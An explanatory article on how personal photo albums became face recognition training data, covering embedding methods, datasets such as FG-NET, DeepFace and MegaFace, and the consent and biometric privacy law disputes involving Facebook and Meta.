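# Consent and provenance in AI training data made from personal photographs

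## How a photo album becomes face recognition training data

Face recognition software decides whether two pictures show the same person. To build it with machine learning, developers give a program a very large number of face photographs, called training data, and mark which ones belong to the same person. They then adjust the program until it can tell people apart, including people it has never processed before. In the 1990s researchers mostly staged these photographs in studios. From the late 2000s they collected them from the web, taking pictures of celebrities as well as personal photographs of holidays, weddings and babies that people had put on sharing sites, backup apps, dating sites and social networks. Developers of general image models later used the same sources, and few in either group asked the people in the pictures for permission.

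Consent here means a person's informed agreement to a stated use of their data. Provenance means the record of where a data item came from, who is in it, what permission someone had to take it, and what others then made from it. Both are hard to establish for a photo archive, which is a collection of personal photographs on a service or website, along with any names, dates, places and captions attached to them. The account holder who uploaded a picture may not have taken it, and the person shown may be a neighbour's child who has no account.

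### From photograph to embedding

First, a program called a face detector draws a box around every face in each photograph, including those in the background. For *FaceNet*, an influential Google system, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) cropped each face along its box and resized the crops to between 96 and 224 pixels a side. Most later systems also align the face. A second program finds landmarks on the eyes, nose and mouth, then shifts, rotates and scales the crop so that these points always fall in the same place. For *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used five landmarks and crops of 112 by 112 pixels, which leave out the other people and the surroundings.

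Each crop then needs an identity label, shared by all crops of the same person. The label does not have to be a name. In ArcFace's equations it is only a class number, so "person 48,211" works just as well for training as "Maria". Removing the names from a dataset therefore does not make its faces less useful for training.

A neural network turns every crop into a face embedding, a list of numbers (128 of them in FaceNet, 512 in ArcFace) that should come out similar for two photographs of one person. A common measure of how similar two embeddings u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

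cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The network's output is useless at the start of training. It improves as training reduces the value of a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the output is. FaceNet uses the triplet loss, which takes three crops at a time: an anchor a, a positive p with the same identity label, and a negative n with a different one.

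L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α)

The loss is zero only when the anchor lies closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. They also scale every embedding to length 1, so the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

Suppose a is a photo of a girl at six, p is a photo of the same girl at sixteen, and n is a photo of her cousin at six. Suppose also that each embedding has two numbers instead of 128.

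| | a | p | n | cos(a, p) | cos(a, n) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Later | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.08 − 1.44 + 0.2 < 0, so 0 |

Early in training, the girl's embedding at six is closer to her cousin's than to her own ten years later. This produces a positive loss, so the training program changes the network's weights slightly. It repeats this over millions of triplets until embeddings of the same person are closer together than embeddings of different people. To use the finished model, a developer picks a cut-off distance below which two photographs count as the same person. In a demonstration with pictures in varied poses and lighting, Schroff and colleagues found that a squared distance of 1.1 separated every same-person pair from every different-person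 pair. At that cut-off, the early embeddings would wrongly match the cousin to the girl (squared distance 0.4), but the later ones would not (1.44).

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that most leading systems now use a different family of losses, which includes ArcFace. The training program keeps one reference vector, or centre, for each identity label, and adjusts the network so that each crop's embedding makes a smaller angle with its own centre than with any other. It adds a penalty of 0.5 radians to the angle with the correct centre, which forces each person's crops into a tighter cluster. After training, Deng and colleagues discard the centres and keep only the network. The released network contains no list of the people whose photographs were used, although those photographs determined its weights. Deleting the photographs later does not change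 the network.

Training a face recognition model this way takes many faces. Schroff and colleagues used 100 to 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. When they varied the amount of data for a smaller model, the share of same-person pairs it accepted as matches rose from 76.3% with 2.6 million images to 85.1% with 26 million, but only to 86.2% with 260 million. Kim and colleagues see a similar flattening in public datasets at around 42 million images or 2 million people. More data did improve accuracy, but the largest collections added rather little for the number of people they included.

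### What albums supply that studio pictures do not

The main American dataset of the 1990s, FERET, was photographed in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996. According to *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of 133 face datasets, the US government spent $6.5 million on it and got 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Papers on datasets of that kind often recorded that the sitters had agreed to take part, but the practice was not uniform. The maker of an early set of 395 people warns users, on a page hosted by the Czech Technical University, that signed release forms do not exist for everyone in it.

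Studio data also had a technical weakness. Raji and Fried describe how early commercial systems failed when the lighting changed, or when a person turned their head, put on a scarf or grew older. Albums are full of such changes. They also contain many relatives, whose resemblance Kim and colleagues list among the hard cases, and a model trained with triplet loss learns most from hard cases. The web pictures that replaced studio sessions were cheap and varied, but Raji and Fried judge that their scale made it "unmanageable to obtain subject consent". Although that is true of a scrape of millions of pictures, it does not rule out collecting fewer and asking for consent.

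Albums also supply labels, and the most direct kind is a name. When someone names a person in a caption, or a friend tags a face, as on Facebook, they do labeling that a dataset maker would otherwise pay someone to do.

When photos have no names attached, a developer can still label the faces, because one account tends to show the same few people repeatedly. The developer can run an existing model over all the faces in the account, group the embeddings that lie close together, and treat each group as one person. Schroff and colleagues applied the grouping step to one user's private collection and got a cluster that held together across changes in pose, lighting and even age. They also tested their models on three personal photo collections totaling about 12,000 images. Grouping within an account is far easier than grouping across the whole web, because the program has to separate a few dozen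 people instead of millions, and two faces in the same photograph almost always belong to different people. Kim and colleagues note that the labels in many large web datasets came from clustering or automatic matching with no manual check, and that mistakes persist in them.

Dates let a developer label faces by age. If a cluster runs from 2004 to 2019, the developer has one face over fifteen years without knowing whose it is, and a first-birthday picture makes it possible to work out the person's age in the others. Researchers have used dates in this way for public figures. *Personalized Age Progression with Bi-level Aging Dictionary Learning* (2017) describes a set of 163,446 celebrity photographs with age labels estimated from when each picture was taken. Family albums often cover every year of childhood, which public photographs of celebrities rarely do.

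### FG-NET, a dataset from family albums

One early research dataset was made mostly from personal photographs. The Face and Gesture Recognition Network (FG-NET), a project of six European institutions with European Union funding, released it in 2004 for research on how faces age. *An Overview of Research Activities in Facial Age Estimation* (Panis and Lanitis, 2015) gives the makers' account. The set has 1,002 images of 82 people, about 12 each, at ages from newborn to 69. The team had digital pictures from recent years but scanned most of the images from prints in personal collections, so their quality depended on the family's camera, the photographic paper and the condition of the prints. The team marked 68 points on every face and recorded age, gender, expression and pose.

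About 61% of the pictures show children under 16, according to *Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2022). The makers' own overview, by Panis and Lanitis, does not mention consent from either the albums' owners or the people in them, so a later user cannot tell from it whether the team asked. The team may well have done so, and with 82 people it could have asked everyone in a few weeks.

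Panis and Lanitis report that the dataset went to more than 4,000 researchers, and they traced 358 publications to 167 institutions in 37 countries. Its makers had mainly wanted to support age progression, the prediction of how a face will look later in life. But the largest share of the publications was on age estimation, for which Panis and Lanitis suggest uses such as enforcing age limits at physical premises and on websites. A parent who lent an album for age progression research would not thereby have agreed to its use for age estimation.

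Later papers also get basic facts about the dataset wrong. *AgeDB* (Moschoglou, 2017) dates it to 2002 and describes its images as "captured under controlled conditions", nearly the opposite of what the makers report. The 2022 forensic paper gives the largest age gap between two pictures of one person as 45 years, while the survey *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (2018) gives it as 54. These errors are small, but this dataset is small, famous and well documented, and the records for a scrape of a million accounts are unlikely to be better.

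### Training set and gallery

A face recognition system can identify a person by name only if they are in its gallery, whether or not the model was trained on their face. The gallery is a stored collection of embeddings from people whose identities the operator knows. A police force may fill its gallery with mugshots, and a border agency with visa pictures. To identify a stranger, the operator uses the trained model to compute an embedding from the new picture, called the probe, and looks for the nearest entries in the gallery.

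*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) found that a face recognition model was somewhat better at identifying people whose photographs it had been trained on. The study used an ArcFace model trained on photographs of 93,431 people, mostly celebrities. It compared 1,000 of those people with 1,000 who were not in the training data, using 50 photographs of each. The researchers added each photograph in turn to a gallery of just over a million images of other people, then searched the gallery with the same person's other 49 photographs, one at a time. The added photograph was the closest match in 79.71% of searches for people in the training data and 75.73% of searches for the others.

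The four-point gap is an average of 1.2 points for men and 6.8 for women. It comes from one model, and the people the model trained on may differ from the others in other ways, since people who appear on two separate lists of celebrities are perhaps more famous and have cleaner labels. The 75.73% is probably more important. A model trained on some people's faces can also find three quarters of the others, so using an album for training mostly affects people who are not in it.

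A company can remove someone from a gallery by deleting their stored embeddings, but removing them from a training set affects only models trained afterward. A photo service can also use the same album both to improve its model and to suggest names for faces in new pictures, so a user who agrees to "face recognition" may not know which use they have accepted.

### Licence, terms and consent

A wedding photograph taken by an aunt, uploaded by a cousin and showing a seven-year-old bridesmaid involves three separate permissions. Companies and researchers have often presented one of these permissions as if it were another.

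As the photographer, the aunt normally owns the copyright. She can license others to copy the picture, for instance under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission that many people attached to their pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Flickr albums came into two face datasets of the 2010s, MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces, through such licences. A copyright licence determines who may copy the picture, but it can't determine what anyone may do with the bridesmaid's face, because the aunt never had the right to license that. Ryan Merkley, then the head of Creative Commons, said in a 2019 statement quoted by Dulhanty and Wong that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

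The cousin accepted the website's terms of service, a contract between the account holder and the company. The terms may give the company wide rights over uploads. But the cousin's acceptance doesn't bind anyone else, and the cousin can hardly pass on the aunt's rights in the picture.

Only the person in a photo, or a parent acting for a child, can consent to the use of their face. Even when one person takes, uploads and appears in the photo, as with an adult's selfie, the permissions stay separate, because accepting general terms in 2009 is not informed agreement to train a face recognition model in 2016. Dulhanty and Wong list seven prominent open training datasets from 2014 to 2018 and find that none of the makers obtained informed consent.

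### What three bodies of law require

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) of 2008 comes closest to requiring permission from the people in a photograph. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release from them or their legally authorised representative. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and may not sell or otherwise profit from them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. Since an amendment in August 2024, repeatedly collecting the same data from one person by the same method counts as a single violation. The Act exempts government agencies and their contractors, as well as many financial institutions. Its definition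 of biometric identifiers excludes photographs, and its definition of biometric information excludes information derived from those excluded items. Storing an album therefore does not trigger the Act, and a company that computes face geometry from one has an obvious argument that it is exempt too.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of biometric data. Its *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing such data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* also lists exceptions for research with safeguards and for data that are manifestly public. For the latter, the regulation requires that the person concerned made the data public, so a cousin's upload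 does not qualify. The legal commentary *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* explains that an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow unique identification. Computing an embedding to search a gallery clearly meets that definition. Training is more arguable, since a developer can say that the purpose was to improve a model and not to identify anyone, although the model is trained only to tell individuals apart. In October 2026, EU member states agreed a position on amending the GDPR, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that easing AI training is among their aims and that negotiations with the other EU institutions came next, so the amendments were not yet law.

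The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general biometric statute to enforce, so it relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives people if its claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent, and private individuals cannot sue under Section 5. Deception law requires a company to keep its promises but does not by itself require it to ask for anyone's consent. A company that promises to use face recognition only when users of its photo app switch it on, and then trains on everybody's albums, risks a deception charge. That risk is much lower if the company promised nothing, though the FTC could still call the practice unfair. The company also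 makes its promise to the account holder, not to a bridesmaid who appears in the album but never opened the app.

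## Name tags on Facebook photographs

Facebook users who uploaded photographs could click on a face and pick a friend's name, and this "tag" linked the face to the friend's account. Other people could tag the same friend in their own pictures. After a few years, a sociable person could have hundreds of named photographs on the site, taken in varied lighting, without having tagged any of them. People tagged each other so that friends would see the pictures, but they also created a dataset of named faces.

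### How Tag Suggestions worked

In 2010 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which proposed a name so that the uploader only had to accept it. Much of what is public about its workings comes from lawsuits. The federal appeals judge Ryan Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, set out four steps:

1. The software looked for human faces in a new photograph and cropped each one it found.
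2. It centred and scaled each crop and turned the face to the front. If this failed, it went no further with that face.
3. It computed a "face signature" from the crop, which was Facebook's term for the embedding of one picture of a face.
4. It compared the signature with stored "face templates", which Facebook made only for its users. It searched only the templates of people who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the uploader. Then it deleted the signature, whether or not it had found a match.

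The templates were the system's gallery, and each search covered only the templates of the uploader's connections, perhaps a few hundred people. When an uploader accepted a suggestion, the photograph gained another tag, so the feature produced labels as well as using them.

A friend with a template had at least turned on a setting, but the software also ran the first three steps on strangers and children in the background, because it could not determine that someone had no template until it had computed a signature and searched. This became the central problem in the *Zellmer* case.

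### DeepFace

The best-known product of Facebook's labeled faces is *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014), a research system that uses a neural network with more than 120 million adjustable weights. The team trained it on 4.4 million labeled faces of 4,030 people, or about 1,100 faces per person, compared with about 12 in FG-NET, the set made from family albums. They sorted each person's pictures by time-stamp and kept the newest 5% for testing, to imitate the task of recognizing someone as they age.

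They trained the network to name the person in each crop. Its last layer had one output for each person in the training set. If o_k is the output for person k, the probability the network gives to that person is

p_k = exp(o_k) / Σ_h exp(o_h)

where the sum runs over everyone in the set. The loss is L = −log p_k, with k the person on the label. When the network gives the right person a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.9 it is 0.11, so training raises the output for the correct person relative to the rest. Afterward, Taigman and colleagues used the output of the layer before the last one as the embedding.

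Having many pictures of each person made the network much more accurate. It misidentified 20.7% of the test faces when trained on a tenth of the photographs, 10.9% with half of them, and 8.7% with all of them. Taigman and colleagues concluded that an even larger dataset would help further, and Google's FaceNet results a year later partly supported this.

DeepFace's main result came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 6,000 pairs of celebrity photographs. The task is to decide whether both pictures in a pair show the same person. DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time and human judges 97.53%, a difference of about 11 pairs. The best earlier system in the paper's comparison scored 96.33%. DeepFace's figure is for a combination of several networks, some of them tuned on the benchmark's own training pairs. A single network without that tuning scored 95.92%, so a model trained on the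 faces of Facebook users could compare celebrities who were not in its training data.

For one network in the combination, the researchers collected 30 faces for each of another 100,000 people. Adding that network raised the accuracy from 97.15% to 97.25%, a gain of six pairs in 6,000 and well within the margin of error. The benchmark may understate the benefit, because accuracy was already close to its ceiling.

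Taigman and colleagues say the main dataset came from "a large collection of photos from Facebook". They collected the second by "the same procedure", which they do not describe. The paper refers readers to a supplement for more about the main dataset, but does not itself say whose accounts the pictures came from, whether those accounts were public, whether any pictures showed children, or whether the people shown had been told. It doesn't mention tags either. It says that humans made the labels and that about 3% of such labels are typically wrong. But the researchers had names, because they checked them against the benchmark's celebrities to make sure nobody appeared in both. Hired annotators could not have named thousands of strangers by looking at them, so the names almost certainly began as users' tags.

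In the paper's introduction, Taigman and colleagues call the social implications of face recognition far reaching, and write that the performance gap between machines and people had so far been a buffer against having to deal with them. Their system closed most of that gap on the main benchmark.

### The Illinois and Texas settlements

Illinois users sued Facebook over Tag Suggestions under BIPA, the state's biometric privacy law. Facebook argued that they had suffered no real injury, which plaintiffs need to sue in US federal court. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with the users. Nelson later summarized the ruling as holding that BIPA protects concrete privacy interests and that making a face template of someone without consent is the "very substantive harm" the Act targets.

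Facebook offered $650 million in July 2020 (Fortune, 2020), and a federal judge approved the settlement in February 2021. The statutory damages help explain the size of the offer. At $1,000 for each negligent violation, a class of a million people could have claimed $1 billion. Because the case ended before trial, no court decided whether Facebook had broken the Act. The appeals court recognized the making of a template as an injury, but it did not rule on whether Facebook could train a network on the same photographs.

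Texas went further in its claims when its attorney general sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, on 14 February 2022 (Vanian, *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the 'most intimate data'*, 2022). The state sued on behalf of both users and non-users of the platform (Michigan Public, *Texas sues Meta, saying it misused facial recognition data*, 2022). It relied on its biometric statute and its law against deceptive trade practices. Digital Watch's *Texas attorney general sues Meta over biometric data collection* quotes an allegation that Meta had knowingly captured biometric information "to train and improve" its face recognition.

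Meta settled with Texas in 2024 for $1.4 billion, according to Chase Tactical's *Meta Quietly Added Facial-Recognition Tech to Smart Glasses*. This was more than twice the Illinois sum, but like the Illinois settlement, it left the allegation about training unproven.

### What Facebook deleted in 2021

In November 2021, between the two settlements, Facebook's head of artificial intelligence, Pesenti (2021), announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that Facebook would stop recognizing people in photographs and videos and would delete more than a billion people's face templates. More than a third of its daily users had turned the setting on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021). Pesenti attributed the decision to growing concern in society and the lack of clear rules from regulators. After the change, the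 automatic picture descriptions that blind users relied on would no longer include the names of people Facebook had recognized.

Deleting the templates emptied the gallery, but Facebook did not say that it would delete the trained model. JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021) reported that the company intended to keep DeepFace. No order required Facebook to destroy the model, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission, also in 2021, required the company behind the photo app Ever to delete models it had trained on users' pictures.

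A company that keeps the photographs, the tags and the neural network can make new templates. Taigman and colleagues reported that DeepFace took a third of a second per image on a single processor core. At that rate, a thousand cores would process one photograph for each of a billion people in about four days. Deleting the templates still helped users, because nobody could search or steal templates that no longer existed. But this protection would last only as long as Facebook chose not to rebuild them, and the deletion did nothing about the use of people's faces in training.

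### Zellmer v. Meta and the people without accounts

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him and the software had computed face signatures from them. He sued under BIPA on behalf of himself and other non-users. Meta argued that nobody could expect it to notify millions of people with whom it had no relationship and get their consent, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds Meta's victory over privacy claims*.

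The trial judge agreed with Meta in 2022. He held that the legislature could not have meant to protect people who were "total strangers to Facebook", since the company would then have to drop Tag Suggestions everywhere to avoid breaking the law in Illinois. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning. The Act forbids a company to collect "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent, and Nelson wrote for the court that the separate mention of persons gives non-customers the same protection. That reading covers people who appear in somebody else's album, however hard it would be for a company to comply.

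Zellmer lost anyway, because the court decided that a face signature was not biometric data. The Act defines "biometric identifier" with a list that includes a scan of face geometry, and Zellmer argued that anything on the list counts. Nelson replied that an identifier, in ordinary English, must identify, and that every item on the list is unique to a person, so a scan of face geometry that cannot identify anyone falls outside the Act. The Act's other category, "biometric information", did not help Zellmer either, because it covers only information used to identify an individual.

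The remaining question was whether a signature could identify a non-user. Meta relied on a sworn statement from one of its product managers, who said that the numbers in a signature do not correspond to the eyes, the nose or the distances between them, that nobody can reconstruct a face from them, and that Facebook does not store them, so non-users are "anonymous to Facebook". Zellmer answered that signatures could be used to predict a person's age and gender, and that Facebook recorded where in the picture a face was. The court found that none of this would identify an individual, and added that the software had once wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. It found no factual dispute that required a trial. It did not decide whether computing a signature and deleting it a moment later would count as "collecting" it.

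In the Technology & Marketing Law Blog post *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, a law professor criticizes the ruling. His main point is that data that identify someone on their own differ from data that can be used to identify someone, and that earlier BIPA decisions had adopted the second test. If a signature counts only when it identifies a person without other data, very little biometric data will qualify. Facebook could combine a non-user's signature with other data, such as the uploader's caption. He also notes that the court rejected the trial judge's worry about the burden on Meta, then used the same worry to support its own reading of "identifier".

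The technology strengthens his objection. A fingerprint does not name anyone either until somebody compares it with a stored print. Facebook computed Zellmer's signatures in the same way as those it used to recognize its users. His could not lead to his name because Facebook had no template for him, so the finding that they "cannot identify" him depends on which templates Facebook had stored. It also matters little that nobody can turn a signature back into a face, since matching does not require that. If friends uploaded five pictures of him, the five signatures should have been similar, and a caption naming him in one picture could have identified him in all five.

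But Facebook did not keep the signatures, so on the court's account of the facts it never did this. Zellmer had to produce evidence that it could, and age and gender predictions were poor evidence. The holding is limited to the record in his case. I think the result is reasonable for Tag Suggestions, but the court's test would allow much more worrying systems.

 

Other courts have not simply followed the Ninth Circuit's opinion. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Biometric Identifiers Must Identify* predicted that it would be influential, but BIPA is an Illinois statute and the Ninth Circuit's interpretation of it is not final. In an Illinois case about face filters in Meta's Messenger apps, Meta argued that it did not use the scans to identify anyone. The judge let the case continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta could link the scans to the names people gave when they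 set up their accounts, the law firm Nelson Mullins reports. In February 2026 the same judge held that the clause in Facebook's terms choosing California law could not override BIPA, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026). In May, Meta petitioned the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, according to Justia's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Rebecca Hartman, et al* (2026). In a separate case about voice recordings, a California judge found it still open to dispute whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a form that could identify the speaker, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

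### NameTag

In June 2026, Wired reporters Mehrotra and Cameron (2026) revealed in *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta's smart glasses contain code* that Meta had put face recognition code for its smart glasses into an app on millions of phones. The code was for a feature Meta internally called NameTag, and it was inactive. If Meta switched it on, it would turn a face in front of the glasses into a faceprint, or embedding, and compare it with faceprints on the wearer's phone. Meta could send updates to the phone's database, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, which cites Wired's reporting. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups had already demanded that Meta scrap the feature because stalkers could use it to identify strangers, according to EPIC's *WIRED* (2026).

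In September, two fathers, one from Illinois and one from California, sued Meta in a federal court in Illinois, with their children as co-plaintiffs. Reports differ on whether they filed on 4 or 8 September. The plaintiffs' law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), gives the earlier date, and a trade report on the suit, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026), appeared on 7 September, which rules out the later one.

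The plaintiffs allege that Meta used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, and extracted and stored faceprints from them. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, these photographs included pictures of non-users. They make a similar claim about Emu and Muse Image, two of Meta's image generation models, which they believe retain information about the identities of people in the training pictures. They are suing for damages and an injunction under BIPA and California's privacy and publicity laws. They propose to represent everyone in the United States whose image someone uploaded to Facebook, Instagram or Meta's generative models since 4 September 2021. The court has not certified any of the proposed classes.

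Meta calls the suit meritless. It says it has not shipped NameTag to consumers and has been open about using public posts to improve its AI products, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026). Meta had earlier denied building a central face database.

The public evidence supports some of these allegations better than others. Wired's analysis is good evidence that Meta wrote and distributed matching code. But code that compares faceprints on a phone does not show which photographs trained the network behind it, or whether Meta filled any gallery from Facebook albums. Meta's statement about public posts makes it likely that some users' photographs were used to train the image generators. It is much harder to establish whether a model trained that way contains anything that counts as a biometric identifier. Under the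 *Zellmer* test, the plaintiffs would have to show that it could identify someone.

In November 2026 Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta argued, among other things, that BIPA does not apply to it because the Act exempts financial institutions and Meta has a financial services subsidiary. If the court accepts this, the Act may no longer protect people pictured in Facebook albums, whatever Meta did with the pictures. The law firm Dorsey had written in June that BIPA law had been shifting in defendants' favor since 2024.

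Meta also argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their own photographs. This is fair in principle, because people should not collect damages for something that may never have happened to them, and a company with billions of pictures may well have left out those of any particular family. But the plaintiffs have no way to find out. Users of Tag Suggestions could tell that Facebook had a template of a friend's face when the friend's name appeared beside it, but training produces no such sign. None of the 4,030 people in the main DeepFace dataset could have learned from the paper, or even from a complete copy of the finished network, that their photographs were included.

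By early December 2026, no ruling on the motion had been reported. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand Meta's training records, which will help them only if Meta kept track of whose photographs it used.

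## Flickr albums in MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces

People outside Meta cannot check which Facebook albums it used for training, but they could often check which Flickr albums were used, because researchers published face datasets made from them and included each picture's web address. Reporters, auditors and lawyers could trace a photograph from a family's account to a dataset, and sometimes to the companies and police forces that had asked for a copy.

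### From a sharing licence to YFCC100M

Flickr opened in 2004 and encouraged its users to put Creative Commons licences on their pictures. These licences let anyone copy a photograph if they credit the photographer. The photographer can also forbid commercial use, forbid altered versions, or require that altered versions carry the same licence. By 2010 Flickr had more than 100 million pictures under these licences.

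In June 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released the Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons 100 Million Dataset, or YFCC100M. *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) describes 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos, uploaded between 2004 and 2014. The photographs came from 578,268 users, according to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015). For each picture, the dataset gave the user, the camera, the date, the licence and a Flickr link, along with any title, description and tags. About 48 million photographs had map coordinates. "Baby" and "family" were among the most common tags.

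Thomee and colleagues wanted researchers to have the same data, and they objected to people who harvested pictures under a loose idea of "academic fair use" and ignored the licences. YFCC100M was more careful about copyright than most collections of its time, since anyone could look up what each photographer had allowed. By their count, 31.8% of the collection was open to commercial use, and their licence figures imply that 31% of the photographs could not be altered. Thomee and colleagues left out items that users had marked as screenshots or "other" but did not otherwise filter by content, so the collection included pictures of weddings, birthdays and other people's children.

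### How MegaFace got labels without names

In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington used YFCC100M to build the first version of MegaFace, a test set of a million faces among which a program had to find one particular person. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) gives the aim as a public dataset "free of licensing restrictions", but the licences on two thirds of the pictures in YFCC100M barred commercial use. The paper also acknowledges that Yahoo had not made YFCC100M for face analysis.

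A training set requires identity labels, which a test set of this kind doesn't need for its million strangers. In *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) added a training set from Flickr because the existing public sets were almost all of celebrities, whose pictures tend to be professional and seldom show children. Their software found 40 million unnamed faces in 130,154 accounts, about 307 per account.

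Grouping all 40 million faces at once failed, and the groups the researchers inspected were simply wrong. They therefore worked on one account at a time. They assumed that nobody appears in two accounts or twice in one photograph, and that a person needs at least three pictures to be worth keeping. For each account, the program took these steps:

1. It computed a face embedding of 1,024 numbers for every face, using an existing face recognition model.
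2. It calculated D, the average distance between all pairs of faces in the account.
3. It linked faces i and j if they came from different photographs and their distance d(i, j) was less than βD, where β is a constant.
4. It gave one identity label to every set of faces joined by links, directly or through other faces, and threw away sets smaller than three.

The threshold depends on D because distances varied from account to account. In one account that Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman describe, faces were on average 0.90 apart and pictures of the same person 0.14 apart. If β were 0.5, the threshold for this account would be 0.45. Suppose a girl's face at seven is 0.40 from her face at three and 0.40 from her face at twelve, but those two are 0.60 apart. The program would not link the pictures at three and twelve directly, but it would link both to the picture at seven, so all three would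 get one label. This chaining works well for an album that follows a child for years, but it can also give two sisters the same label, even if they appear together in one photograph, when a third picture is close to both of them.

The printed value of β is 5.5, which cannot be right for the formula as written. At most 1/5.5 of a set of distances can exceed 5.5 times their average, so the program would link at least four fifths of the eligible pairs in a large account, regardless of whose faces they showed. The researchers probably measured β on a different scale. An outsider could not recreate the labels from the paper alone.

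The grouping left some clusters of blurred images and things that were not faces, and some good clusters with a few strangers in them. In both cases the average distance inside the cluster was unusually large. The program removed the faces that contributed most to that distance, and dropped the whole cluster if that did not help. To tune these rules, Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman made artificial clusters from two datasets with known identities, one of which was FG-NET, the set of scanned family prints. In these artificial clusters, purity, the share of faces in a cluster that belong there, rose from about 85% to 98%, but only 35% of the faces were kept. A real album with several similar-looking brothers is probably harder.

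Training on these faces worked well for some tasks. The best team that used only the new set picked the right celebrity from among a million other faces 75.8% of the time, about as well as the leading teams had done with private data. But on FG-NET's pictures of people at different ages, the best result was 38.2%. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman suggest that the albums may have covered too few years of a person's life.

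### Fourteen people per account

The finished training set had 4,753,320 faces and 672,057 identities. In an audit published on his site Exposing.ai as *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021), Adam Harvey counted 3,311,471 source photographs from 48,383 accounts.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faces per identity | 4,753,320 / 672,057 | 7.1 |
| Faces per photograph | 4,753,320 / 3,311,471 | 1.4 |
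| Photographs per account | 3,311,471 / 48,383 | 68.4 |
| Identities per account | 672,057 / 48,383 | 13.9 |

The average account therefore supplied 68 photographs of 14 people. If each account belonged to a different person, and all of them appeared in the set, account holders would make up 48,383 of the 672,057 identities, or 7%. The other 93% would be relatives, friends, guests and passers-by, who had not chosen the licence and may not have known that the pictures were online.

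The real share of uploaders could be somewhat higher, because the program may have split one person into several identities, such as a man with and without a beard. It also counted twice anyone who appeared in two accounts, so 672,057 is the number of clusters, not the exact number of people. Neither error seems likely to change the results much.

The software processed more people's faces than ended up in the dataset. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman kept about 12% of their 40 million crops, and 69% of the rejected ones belonged to groups of fewer than three. Some of those were not faces, but others showed people such as a wedding guest photographed once in the background, whose face the program had measured before discarding it.

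### What the Exposing.ai audit found

Harvey checked the licences of all 3,311,471 photographs. The photographers had prohibited commercial use of 2,284,369 of them, or 69%, and allowed it for the other 31%. Commercial use is prohibited for almost the same share of YFCC100M as a whole, 68%, as one would expect if the makers of MegaFace chose faces without regard to licence.

Every licence required credit to the photographer, and MegaFace gave none. Its record for each picture contained the position of the face, 68 points on it, and a direct link to the image file. The makers left out the photographer's name and the licence, although they had both from YFCC100M. Anyone who downloaded MegaFace had to go back to YFCC100M to see which pictures were closed to commercial use.

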